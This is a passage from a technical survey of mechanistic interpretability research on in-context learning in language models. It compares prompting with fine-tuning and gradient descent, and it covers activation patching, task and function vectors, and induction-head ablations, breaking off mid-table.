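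Deutch and colleagues then devised a version of fine-tuning that respects layer causality. They applied the model's final normalisation and output matrix to each layer's output to get an early guess at the next token, and used the error in that guess to update only that layer's weights. With this method, the similarity between fine-tuning and prompting rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for changes in attention output and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores, but both figures fell on the news dataset.

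The new method's gradients were also much larger, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this caused part of the improvement. The scores are still low, so the layer-by-layer version leaves most of the effect of prompting unexplained.

### Order and output probabilities

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) based their main argument on the order of the examples in the prompt. Standard gradient descent averages the error over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. Prompted models, however, often change their answers when the order changes. Any algorithm equivalent to in-context learning must be equally sensitive to order, which rules out this form of gradient descent.

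Sensitivity to the order of the examples doesn't rule out gradient descent that takes them one at a time, because its result also depends on the order. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a slope that starts at 0, and each step changes the slope by 0.2 times the input times the error. Training on 1 → 3 and then 2 → 4 gives a slope of 0.6 and then 1.72. In the reverse order, the slope goes to 1.6 and then 1.88. Deutch and colleagues made this reply, since Dai and colleagues had taken the examples one by one.

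Shen and colleagues also measured how sensitive each method was to the order of the demonstrations. They gave LLaMA-7B eight news demonstrations in ten different orders and recorded how much its next-token probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more with prompting than after fine-tuning, including fine-tuning with Adam and stochastic gradient descent, two common training methods that can update on a few examples at a time. GPT-J and Qwen-7B showed the same difference.

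But this fine-tuning made 200 passes through the examples, with measurements every 20 passes, and it became less sensitive to order as training continued. Dai and colleagues made a single pass, where order should matter most. The measurements therefore don't settle the single-pass case, which the reply was about.

Order remains a problem for recent models. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) reports large differences in accuracy when the same items are reordered, although the models' task was to process the items rather than learn from them.

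In another test, Shen and colleagues compared the ten most likely next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning, using one to eight demonstrations from four datasets. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, where they guessed a small internal model might be. The top ten tokens overlapped more between two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders than between a prompted model and any fine-tuned one.

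Fine-tuning also needed far more data than prompting. On the news dataset, its accuracy rose from 42% with eight examples to 69% with 512. With a single demonstration, one of the fine-tuning settings usually matched the accuracy of prompting, but the best setting varied between datasets and the output probabilities still differed from those of prompting.

This test is hard to interpret because fine-tuned models also differed from one another. Copies trained with different step sizes or for different lengths of time often shared few likely tokens, so part of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning may come from the choice of training settings. The value matrix of one layer is also only one of a vast number of places to look for an internal model, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search them all.

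They also object that the hand-built key and query matrices of von Oswald and colleagues would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, while the real matrices have far fewer values near zero. This argument is weaker, because rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would fill in the zeros without changing what the hand-built layer computes.

### Training weights to imitate a prompt

More recent work has tried to make the two methods more alike. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) first compared activations under prompting with those after fine-tuning, using Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion weights. The activations were fairly similar in the first and last layers but diverged in the middle.

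The team then trained the weights in two stages. They first gave the model a query without demonstrations and trained its attention outputs to match those it had produced with demonstrations. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers in the ordinary way. With four examples from SST-2, Qwen3-4B reached 65.2% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning alone, 85.4% with prompting and 90.4% after both stages. This shows that there are weights that make the model behave more as if it had seen the demonstrations, but training on the correct answers alone didn't produce them.

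Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, changed the starting point instead. They looked for weights $\theta$ from which a single gradient step on a text $c$ would have the same effect on the answer to a question $q$ as putting $c$ in the prompt:

$$P_{\theta'}(\text{answer} \mid q) \approx P(\text{answer} \mid c, q), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(c, \theta).$$

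Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting the words of $c$. The team took such a step on many texts and adjusted $\theta$ each time to improve the answers that followed. The next table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on questions about short passages (SQuAD) and on continuing Wikipedia text (WikiText):

| Method | SQuAD | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step from ordinary weights | 47.3% | 29.1% |
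| One gradient step from specially trained weights | 58.6% | 37.2% |
| Text in the prompt | 87.7% | 43.0% |

The special training closed 28% of the gap on SQuAD and 58% on WikiText. These figures come from training on the correct answers, but training on the prompted model's own predictions worked almost as well. Accuracy on SQuAD reached 72.0% when Zhang and colleagues restricted the changes to low-rank matrices (LoRA). The benefit was specific to the data, and accuracy on SQuAD was only 48% after special training on WikiText.

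This study used passages of facts rather than demonstrations, so it is only indirect evidence about in-context learning. It does suggest that one gradient step on a pretrained model doesn't naturally have the same effect as a prompt. Longer training on more varied texts might narrow the gap, as the researchers expect.

### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

Natural-language datasets make it hard to see how a model generalises, because its pretraining already covers a lot about subjects such as reviews and news. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead used an artificial task in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, representing a point on a square grid. A straight line divided the grid into two classes with meaningless names, "Baz" and "Rud". The researchers gave Llama 3 8B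 the same examples in the same order, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, then mapped its answers for all 10,000 points.

The prompted and fine-tuned models had similar overall accuracy, but their maps differed. With few examples, the prompted model tended to extend a label along the row or column of a point it had seen. It also favoured boundaries near the diagonal, as if the label depended on which number was larger. Its boundary was too steep when the true boundary was at 30° and too shallow when the true boundary was at 60°. The fine-tuned model favoured the diagonal less and was more confident in its answers. Confavreux and colleagues saw the same tendencies when prompting Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, and weaker versions of them when they replaced the numbers with adjectives ranging from "abysmal" to "amazing".

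The order of the labels could also override the task. When the two classes strictly alternated in the prompt and the last example belonged to class 2, the model assigned every query to class 1, even points that appeared in the prompt labeled as class 2. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

Gradient descent on separate examples doesn't easily explain this, because the alternation is a relation between examples and isn't present in any one of them. If gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, its latest step would also tend to favour class 2. Continuing a pattern of labels explains the behaviour more directly.

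Fine-tuning collapsed the middle-layer activations into two opposite directions, one for each class. Under prompting, the activations kept more information about the particular numbers. Confavreux and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models looks more like inference using expectations from pretraining than literal gradient descent. They note that their evidence is correlational, since they didn't alter the activations to see whether the mistakes changed.

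### What resemblance says about the algorithm

*The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning behaved like classifiers trained by gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, but also like nearest-neighbour classifiers, which store the examples and give a new input the label of the most similar ones. Nearest-neighbour classifiers take no gradient steps, so similar behaviour can't show that the model performs gradient descent.

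Activations have the same limitation, as an experiment by Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, demonstrates. They gave leading AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, access to the weights of the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. From 16 examples, these editors had to change the weights so that the small model did a task with no demonstrations, and they weren't allowed to compute gradients. The six tasks included antonyms and doubling:

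| Method | Antonyms | Doubling a number | Adding 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 demonstrations in the prompt | 93.6% | 80.6% | 83.9% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 90.5% | 99.8% | 67.4% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 90.0% | 99.1% | 81.7% |
| Weights edited by GPT-6 Astra | 87.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

Across the tasks, the fine-tuned models gave the same output as the prompted model on 81–83% of items, and the edited models did so on 83–85%. After the last layer, the change that fine-tuning made to the residual stream had a cosine similarity of 0.72–0.82 with the change that the prompt made, compared with 0.67–0.87 for the edited models. On these measures, models whose weights were edited without gradient descent match the prompted model as closely as fine-tuned models do.

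The agreement in outputs is weak evidence that prompting and fine-tuning work the same way, because two models with these accuracies and unrelated mistakes would both be right on just under 80% of items. Shared mistakes would be stronger evidence, but when the prompted model was wrong, the fine-tuned models repeated its answer only 13–18% of the time. The similarity after the last layer is also unsurprising, because models about to produce the same word need similar activations there.

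Fine-tuning and prompting can reach the same accuracy under one set of conditions but differ under another. When tasks were reworded in five unfamiliar ways, fine-tuned models scored 17–30%, while prompting with demonstrations in the new wording scored 79.9%. Part of this gap arises because only the prompted model saw an example of the new wording. Still, a fine-tuned model that matches prompting in one format may have learned something much narrower.

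A mismatch between prompting and fine-tuning can rule out an algorithm that makes a definite prediction. For example, gradient descent on the averaged error ignores the order of the examples, so order sensitivity rules it out. But a mismatch can't rule out gradient descent on some unspecified model inside the network, because that hypothesis doesn't predict what fine-tuning the whole network would do. To test that hypothesis, researchers would have to find the inner model's weights in the activations and edit them, as in the earlier example of replacing a slope of 2 with a slope of 3.

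## Extracting a task from demonstrations and injecting it elsewhere

Two runs of a model can have similar activations without sharing a mechanism, so researchers also change an activation and see whether the answer changes. For the antonym prompt, they can take an activation from a run with demonstrations and put it into a run on "fast →" alone. If the model then answers "slow", that activation contained enough information about the task to replace the demonstrations, at least for this query.

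### Activation patching

Activation patching overwrites some of the activations in one run of a model with activations saved from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure, which starts from two similar prompts. For antonyms they could be:

> Clean: hot → cold, tall → short, fast →
>
> Corrupted: hot → short, tall → cold, fast →

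Both prompts contain the same words, but only the clean one pairs opposites, so the model should be more likely to answer "slow" there. The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs it on the corrupted prompt and overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single attention head at the last arrow, with its saved value. If "slow" becomes more likely, the activation carries something that depends on the correct pairing. This comparison can't find the components that handle English words or arrows in general, because both prompts contain the same words and arrows.

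Patching can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Suppose that two heads carry information about the task:

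| How the model uses the two heads | One clean head in the corrupted run | One corrupted head in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Restores "slow" | No effect |
| It needs both heads | No effect | Loses "slow" |

A patched activation reflects the computation in all earlier layers. Restoring an activation in layer 14 may bring back the answer, but this doesn't show how layers 1 to 13 produced that activation.

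### Overwriting the arrow with a task vector

The simplest way to move a task is to copy the whole residual stream at the last arrow. But if the activation comes from the prompt that ends in "fast →", it may already contain the answer "slow", and copying it would prove little. Hendel and colleagues therefore extract the activation with a dummy query, such as "early":

1. Run the model on "hot → cold, tall → short, early →" and save the residual stream at the last arrow after layer $L$.
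2. Run the model on "fast →" as far as layer $L$.
3. Overwrite the arrow's residual stream with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.

With $S$ for the demonstrations, $x'$ for the dummy query and $x$ for the real one, the saved task vector and the patch are

$$\theta = h_L(\rightarrow \mid S, x'), \qquad h_L(\rightarrow \mid x) := \theta .$$

If the answer is "slow" rather than "late", $\theta$ must have carried the relation and not just the answer to the dummy query. The patch also erases all the information about "fast" at the arrow's position. Heads after layer $L$ must read "fast" again from its own position, and later layers combine it with $\theta$.

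Hendel and colleagues chose $L$ by testing different layers on a separate set of examples. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in models of different sizes. This makes sense because at an early layer the arrow's activation contains little information from the demonstrations, while near the output it is already turning into the answer "late" and few layers remain to process "fast".

"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights on 18 tasks with one-token answers, covering translation, grammar, facts and simple operations on letters. On average, models given the task vector instead of demonstrations kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations, while the same models with neither reached only 10–20%. For antonyms, LLaMA 13B scored 19% with neither, 74% with the vector and 80% with demonstrations, so the vector recovered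 about nine-tenths of the benefit.

Some individual results differ greatly from the averages. On naming the previous letter of the alphabet, the same model's accuracy fell from 50% with demonstrations to 34% with the patch. Pythia 2.8B's accuracy on English to Spanish fell from 76% to 26%. But LLaMA 13B was more accurate at naming the next letter with the vector (100%) than with the demonstrations (94%).

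In another experiment, the demonstrations stayed in the prompt but showed a different task from the one in the vector:

| Task in the demonstrations | Task in the injected vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no patch | Accuracy on the injected task, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

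After the patch, heads at the arrow could still attend to the demonstrations, yet the model usually did the injected task. Hendel and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on the vector and largely disregards the demonstrations. This conclusion may be too strong, because the heads after layer $L$ compute their attention queries from the patched activation and so may no longer attend to the demonstrations in the usual way. The model usually follows the vector when it conflicts with the demonstrations, but later attention to the demonstrations could still contribute when the two agree.

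How well the vector works depends heavily on which token it is extracted from. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with Gemma 3 models on 14 simple tasks, using question-and-answer prompts. Activations from the colon just before the answer restored the task in most cases, while those from other formatting tokens, such as the letter that marks a question, had almost no effect on most tasks.

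A simple linear classifier could still identify the task almost perfectly from the activations at any of these tokens. Activations can therefore distinguish one task from others even when injecting them into another prompt doesn't make the model perform that task.

### Summing the heads that carry the task

Todd and colleagues also wanted to know which attention heads bring the task to the arrow. They took only prompts that the model answered correctly and averaged each head's output at the last token. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$ and a set $P_t$ of prompts for task $t$, the average is

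$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p).$$

They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, like the corrupted prompt above, and replaced the output of one head at a time with its average. The head's score is the increase in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$\text{score}(a_{\ell j}) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big),$$

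where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt. If the probability of "slow" rises from 10% to 25%, for instance, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt.

After averaging the scores over many prompts and tasks, Todd and colleagues kept the heads that scored highest. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they kept 10 of the 448 heads, and in Llama 2 70B they kept 100 of 5,120. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs, and the edit adds it to the residual stream at the last token:

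$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j)\in\mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}, \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t .$$

The set $\mathcal A$ contains the same heads for every task, so the antonym vector and the French vector differ only in those heads' average outputs. The main experiments added the vector at a single layer, about a third of the way through the network, whereas in an ordinary run the heads add their outputs at several layers.

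Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on queries that the model could answer with ten demonstrations, so a perfect replacement would score 100%. The table gives averages over six tasks, including antonyms:

| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
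| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors work much better when the prompt contains shuffled demonstrations than when it contains none. Shuffled demonstrations still show the layout and the kind of word used as an answer, and the vector may supply only part of this information. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

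Selecting heads also made a large difference. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of the whole residual stream to GPT-J, accuracy on the six tasks rose only from 5.5% to 9.5%.

The antonym vector must do more than make certain answer words more likely. Passing it through the model's output step does give words related to reversal, such as "negate" and "counterpart". But when Todd and colleagues built a new vector that matched the 100 most likely of these words, it scored 4.8% on antonyms, compared with 48.2% for the original. A list of likely words would be a poor guide to antonyms anyway, since every query has a different answer.

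### Transfer to other prompts

A vector that represents the task itself should work in prompts unlike those that produced it. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J's vectors in 20 other prompt layouts, with different prefixes and separators between inputs and outputs. Zero-shot accuracy averaged 40.0% with the vectors and 6.2% without them, but it varied considerably between layouts.

They also put single words into ordinary English sentences and added the antonym vector at the last token and at each token generated after it. An answer counted as correct if the antonym appeared within five tokens:

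| Start of the sentence | GPT-J | With the antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The correct completion of the last sentence is a synonym, but the model still produced an antonym about half the time. The vectors can also have effects beyond the demonstrated task. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J sometimes gave the translation and then continued the sentence in French, although the demonstrations contained only single words.

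Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested whether task vectors transfer between prompt templates, using 12 tasks, six models and eight templates per task. Each vector was the average residual stream with demonstrations minus the average without them, which is simpler than Todd and colleagues' sums of attention head outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, using an antonym vector with a different template from the one it came from lowered accuracy by less than ten percentage points.

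This test of transfer is less demanding than it appears. Every template named its task, as in "The opposite of x is", so the model could often work out what to do without the vector. Nadaf also reports the best result over all layers and vector strengths. The vectors had the most effect on tasks where zero-shot accuracy was already high, which suggests that they strengthen abilities the model already has, as Nadaf also concludes.

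Function vectors are less consistent across larger changes in prompt format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for seven relations from open-ended prompts in English and another language, and from multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same question format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so the format affected them more than the relation did.

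They also looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts showed the same relation, whatever the format, and named the sum of those outputs a concept vector. In one test, the prompt mixed antonym pairs with English-to-French pairs and ended with the query "salty". Adding different antonym vectors to Llama 3.1 70B had these effects, in percentage points:

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Largest increases with the function vector | Largest increase with the concept vector |
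|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" and "dou", the starts of French words, +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts thus reproduced their punctuation more than the idea of an antonym. Concept vectors were generally steadier across formats, but they had smaller effects when the formats matched and almost none on zero-shot prompts. The two kinds of vector also come from mostly different heads. In every model, the 20 heads that represent a relation most consistently included at most four of the 20 that do most to restore the answer.

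These results are compatible with Todd and colleagues' findings across 20 layouts, since none of those layouts changed the type of question. A function vector seems to encode both the task and some of the form in which the demonstrations presented it.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

If vectors represent tasks, arithmetic on them might produce new tasks. Todd and colleagues used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and naming the capital of the first, and combined them into a vector for naming the capital of the last:

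$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{first capital}} + v_{\text{last copy}} - v_{\text{first copy}} .$$

For this list, the right answer is "Paris". They tried the same method on eight tasks with GPT-J, this time counting all queries, including those the model couldn't answer from demonstrations. Four of the results were:

| Task, applied to the last item | Ten demonstrations | Vector extracted from demonstrations | Composed vector |
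|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Give the first letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Give an antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

Todd and colleagues suggest that the model may use separate mechanisms to choose a word from the list and to transform it, and that different parts of the vector can trigger each one. That would explain why composition worked for capitals, but composition failed for translation, which also has these two steps.

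The composed vector outperformed the ten demonstrations on three of the eight tasks. It can't have been a copy of their effect there, because it led to answers that the demonstrations didn't. The arithmetic is good evidence that the network can respond to sums of task information, but weaker evidence that it forms such sums when processing a prompt.

### In-context vectors

Liu and colleagues' in-context vectors method treats the demonstrations as a shift of the model's latent state. It looks for a direction that leads from the demonstrations' inputs to their outputs. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) applied it to several tasks, including antonyms, in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*.

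The method records the last token's activations in every layer, once for the input $x_i$ and once for the output $y_i$. Joining the layers end to end gives two long vectors, and their difference is $\Delta_i = h(y_i) - h(x_i)$. The in-context vector is the principal direction of these differences, the unit vector that captures as much of them as possible:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\; \sum_i (u^{\top}\Delta_i)^2 .$$

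Suppose two demonstrations have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their principal direction is (1, 0), which keeps what they have in common and drops the part that differs.

The method then cuts $v$ back into one piece $v_\ell$ per layer and adds the pieces at every layer and every token position:

$$h'_{\ell, i} = h_{\ell, i} + \lambda\, v_\ell ,$$

where $i$ numbers the tokens and $\lambda$ is a strength that the experimenter chooses. A function vector, by comparison, normally enters at one layer and at the end of the prompt.

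Like any fixed shift, this recipe has trouble with antonyms, because "hot → cold" and "cold → hot" require opposite directions. For such tasks, Brumley and colleagues instead compared a question followed by the right answer with the same question followed by a random answer. For "hot", the difference then runs from a random word to "cold", and for "cold" it runs from a random word to "hot". The relation between question and answer is more likely to be what these differences share.

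This change had a large effect on a simpler task, capitalising a word. Llama 2-Chat 7B scored 28.8% without a vector, 25.9% with an in-context vector made by the original method, and 66.5% with the question-and-answer version. In-context vectors also improved performance on antonyms with zero-shot prompts, although function vectors did better.

The method was more successful at changing tone. When Brumley and colleagues used it to turn complaints positive, the share of positive outputs rose from 23.8% to 86.5%. After a complaint about a car rental firm, for example, the model produced praise for the firm's prices and staff. But the text became less fluent, and some outputs on similar tasks broke down into repeated punctuation and formatting. A version closer to the original method gave more fluent text but weaker effects.

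A fixed shift suits changing tone better than finding antonyms, since every complaint has to move in roughly the same direction. Brumley and colleagues offer another explanation for the weaker results on precise tasks: the information may not lie along a single direction in the activations they compared.

### Implicit In-context Learning

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit In-context Learning*, scale the model's own activations as well as adding to them. Their method runs each demonstration separately, so "hot → cold" and "tall → short" never appear in the same prompt. It collects the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network at the last token of every layer, and averages them over the demonstrations. The resulting averages, $\bar a_\ell$ and $\bar m_\ell$, go into the query's residual stream like this:

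$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \big(\lambda^a_\ell\, \bar a_\ell + \beta^a_\ell\, a_\ell\big) + \big(\lambda^m_\ell\, \bar m_\ell + \beta^m_\ell\, m_\ell\big),$$

where $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs that the layer computes for the query. The form resembles the exact edit for a single head, $u = w u' + b$, but each layer has only one pair of scalars for all its attention heads together.

The scalars start at $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$. Gradient descent then adjusts them to make the demonstrations' labels more likely, with random noise added to the activations so that the result doesn't depend too closely on a few examples. Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, has 128 scalars to train.

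On nine text classification datasets, Llama 2 7B averaged 58.1% accuracy zero-shot, 75.1% with this edit and 76.4% with the demonstrations in its prompt. Replacing the averaged activations with random noise lowered accuracy to 34.6%, so their content matters. But training on the labels may also put some information about the task into the scalars, since Li, Xu and colleagues found that the trained scalars alone could be used to identify similar tasks. The result is therefore better evidence of how well a simple affine edit can work after some training than of what the model does with demonstrations by itself.

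### Negation

Most of these tests use single words, where a short list of examples makes the rule obvious. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) compares an antonym task with two tasks on whole sentences. One is to find the negation word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". The other is to find its scope, the part of the sentence it negates. The researchers asked for the scope in several ways, such as copying it out, putting brackets around it or giving only its last word.

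They extracted both task vectors and function vectors from ten demonstrations and tested them in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. Like Todd and colleagues, they included only queries that the model could answer with demonstrations. When the task was to find the negation word, the vectors restored about 90% of correct answers in GPT-J and about 80% in Qwen3-4B at the best layers. When the task was to find the scope of the negation, the vectors restored between 0 and 50% at the best layers, depending on the model, the vector and the answer format.

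Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest two reasons for the low accuracy on scope: tasks with answers of several tokens may be harder to recognise from examples, and the models may not have properly grasped the idea of scope from the demonstrations. The first can't be the whole reason, since the vectors also did poorly when the answer was only the last word of the scope. The test excluded queries that were too hard for the models, so those can't explain the low accuracy.

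Success at finding the negation word doesn't imply much understanding either. With ten demonstrations, the two models scored 62.0% and 64.3% on that task, while a baseline meant to detect simple shortcuts scored 64.7%. A vector may have done little more than make the models pick out words such as "not" and "no".

Task vectors generally did better than function vectors on scope, and they worked at later layers. Yanaka and Yamamoto point out that overwriting an activation removes what the zero-shot run had already computed there, while adding a vector keeps it. In a late layer, those earlier computations could include the beginnings of a wrong answer.

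### Sufficiency and normal use

An injected vector can be sufficient for a task without being what the model normally relies on. All the experiments above restore a task in a run that lacks useful demonstrations, so they test sufficiency. In the patched run on "fast →", the task information can come only from the arrow's activation at layer $L$, but in a run with demonstrations, later heads can also collect it from "cold" and "short". If either source is enough on its own, the patch will succeed even in a model that usually depends on those later heads.

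To test for this, an experimenter could apply the opposite patch, leaving the demonstrations in the prompt and overwriting the arrow's activation at layer $L$ with the one from the zero-shot run. If the model still answered "slow", the later heads would have supplied the task without the original activation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that experimenters who use patches to restore a behaviour also remove components, such as attention heads, and test unrelated activations and new prompts.

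A vector can also work by a route that ordinary prompts never use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens when researchers patch only one direction of an activation. Suppose that an activation has two entries. The first differs between prompts, but no later component reads it. The second controls the output, but it is 0 on both prompts, so it normally does nothing. Let the activation be (2, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 0) on the corrupted one, and patch along the diagonal direction $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$:

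$$(0,0) + d\,d^{\top}\big[(2,0) - (0,0)\big] = (1, 1).$$

The patch changes the second entry from 0 to 1, which changes the output, even though the difference between the two prompts had no effect on the output before the patch. The experimenter could therefore wrongly conclude that this direction carries the task. Copying the whole activation would give (2, 0) and correctly leave the output unchanged. Checking the size of the edit won't reveal the problem because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, an edit of this kind is never longer than the natural difference between the two activations.

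Hendel and colleagues avoid this error because they copy an entire activation that the model produced at the same layer and the same kind of token. Function vectors and in-context vectors are open to it because they are sums and directions that researchers constructed, and the model may not produce them in that form when it reads demonstrations.

Vectors can work well even if they don't come from demonstrations. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, added an arbitrary vector to zero-shot runs and trained it by gradient descent to make the right answers more likely, keeping the model's weights fixed. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy on seven tasks, including antonyms. Extracted task vectors and function vectors averaged about 37–38%, and eight demonstrations in the prompt averaged just under 80%.

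The trained vectors also worked in late layers, where extracted ones usually fail. Todd and colleagues had taken that failure as evidence that function vectors trigger nonlinear computation in the layers after them. But on a sentiment task, Yang, Cho and colleagues could describe most of a trained vector's effect on the last layer as multiplication by a fixed matrix. At least some vectors may therefore work more simply than Todd and colleagues supposed.

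When Yang, Cho and colleagues moved the injection from the last token of the prompt to the fourth, the trained vectors still averaged 78.4%, while extracted task vectors dropped to 2.2% and function vectors to 2.7%. The network can evidently use task information injected at the fourth token, even though vectors extracted from demonstrations are almost useless there.

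## Removing attention heads to see which ones in-context learning needs

Injecting a vector shows what is enough to evoke a task. To find out what a model relies on when it reads demonstrations normally, researchers use ablation, which means removing parts of the network and measuring how much worse it performs. They usually ablate an attention head by replacing its output with its average output over many texts (mean ablation). This erases whatever the head had taken from the current prompt but keeps the activation at a normal size, which setting it to zero would not.

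Most of these experiments compare induction heads, which copy from earlier text, with function-vector heads, whose average outputs add up to a function vector. If in-context learning depends mainly on copying, a stored vector can replace only part of it, because what the model has to copy changes with the query.

### How an induction head copies

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, then some other words, then A again. In a story, A could be "Mrs" and B "Dursley". Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict B:

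1. At B, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and adds a mark to B's residual stream, recording that A came before. This is a previous-token head.
2. At the second A, the induction head in a later layer forms an attention query that matches keys with the mark for A. B has this mark, so the head attends to B.
3. The head copies B's identity into the residual stream at the second A, which makes the model more likely to output B next.

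The match depends on the mark, not on B itself, so the circuit works for any pair of tokens, even random ones. It needs two layers because B must already have its mark when the induction head forms B's key. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs in GPT-2 of a different version, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first A to the second A, and the induction head looks one place after that position to find B.

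To identify induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, they measure how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the current token in the first copy. The head's score is the average share of its attention that goes there.

In the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, hot →", a head that matches the last two tokens would attend to "cold" and copy the right answer. If the query were "fast" instead, no head could copy the answer, because "slow" isn't in the prompt.

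### The evidence from training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at predicting the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The gap in prediction error between the two positions grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, so the models gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, hardly improved on this measure.

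To test whether the link was causal, the team changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \alpha\, k_j + (1-\alpha)\, k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This does the previous-token head's job, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models then did improve, and deeper models improved earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models also eliminated almost all of the improvement.

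The team had no ablations for its largest models. It also points out that the abrupt change could be when models learn to combine heads across layers in general, in which case other mechanisms would appear at the same time.

Predicting tokens better later in a text is also a different ability from learning a task from demonstrations. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training text completed a token pair that had already occurred in the same passage, so copying could predict them. The sudden jump in improvement disappeared when they measured only positions where copying doesn't help, which suggests that the original measure mostly tracks copying.

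In one case closer to demonstrations, Olsson and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was a fruit or an animal. One induction head put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the same category, even though the words differed. But they didn't remove this head to see whether the model's answers depended on it.

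### Removing induction heads from larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores from Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

Their main tasks used labels with no relevant meaning, "Foo" and "Bar", so the model had to learn them from the prompt. In one task, "Foo" meant that a string of letters repeated a pair, as in X H X H. In another, it meant a fruit followed by an animal, while "Bar" meant a piece of furniture followed by a profession. With ten demonstrations, Llama 3 8B had these accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

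| Task | All heads | Without top 1% of induction heads | Without top 3% | Without 3% random heads |
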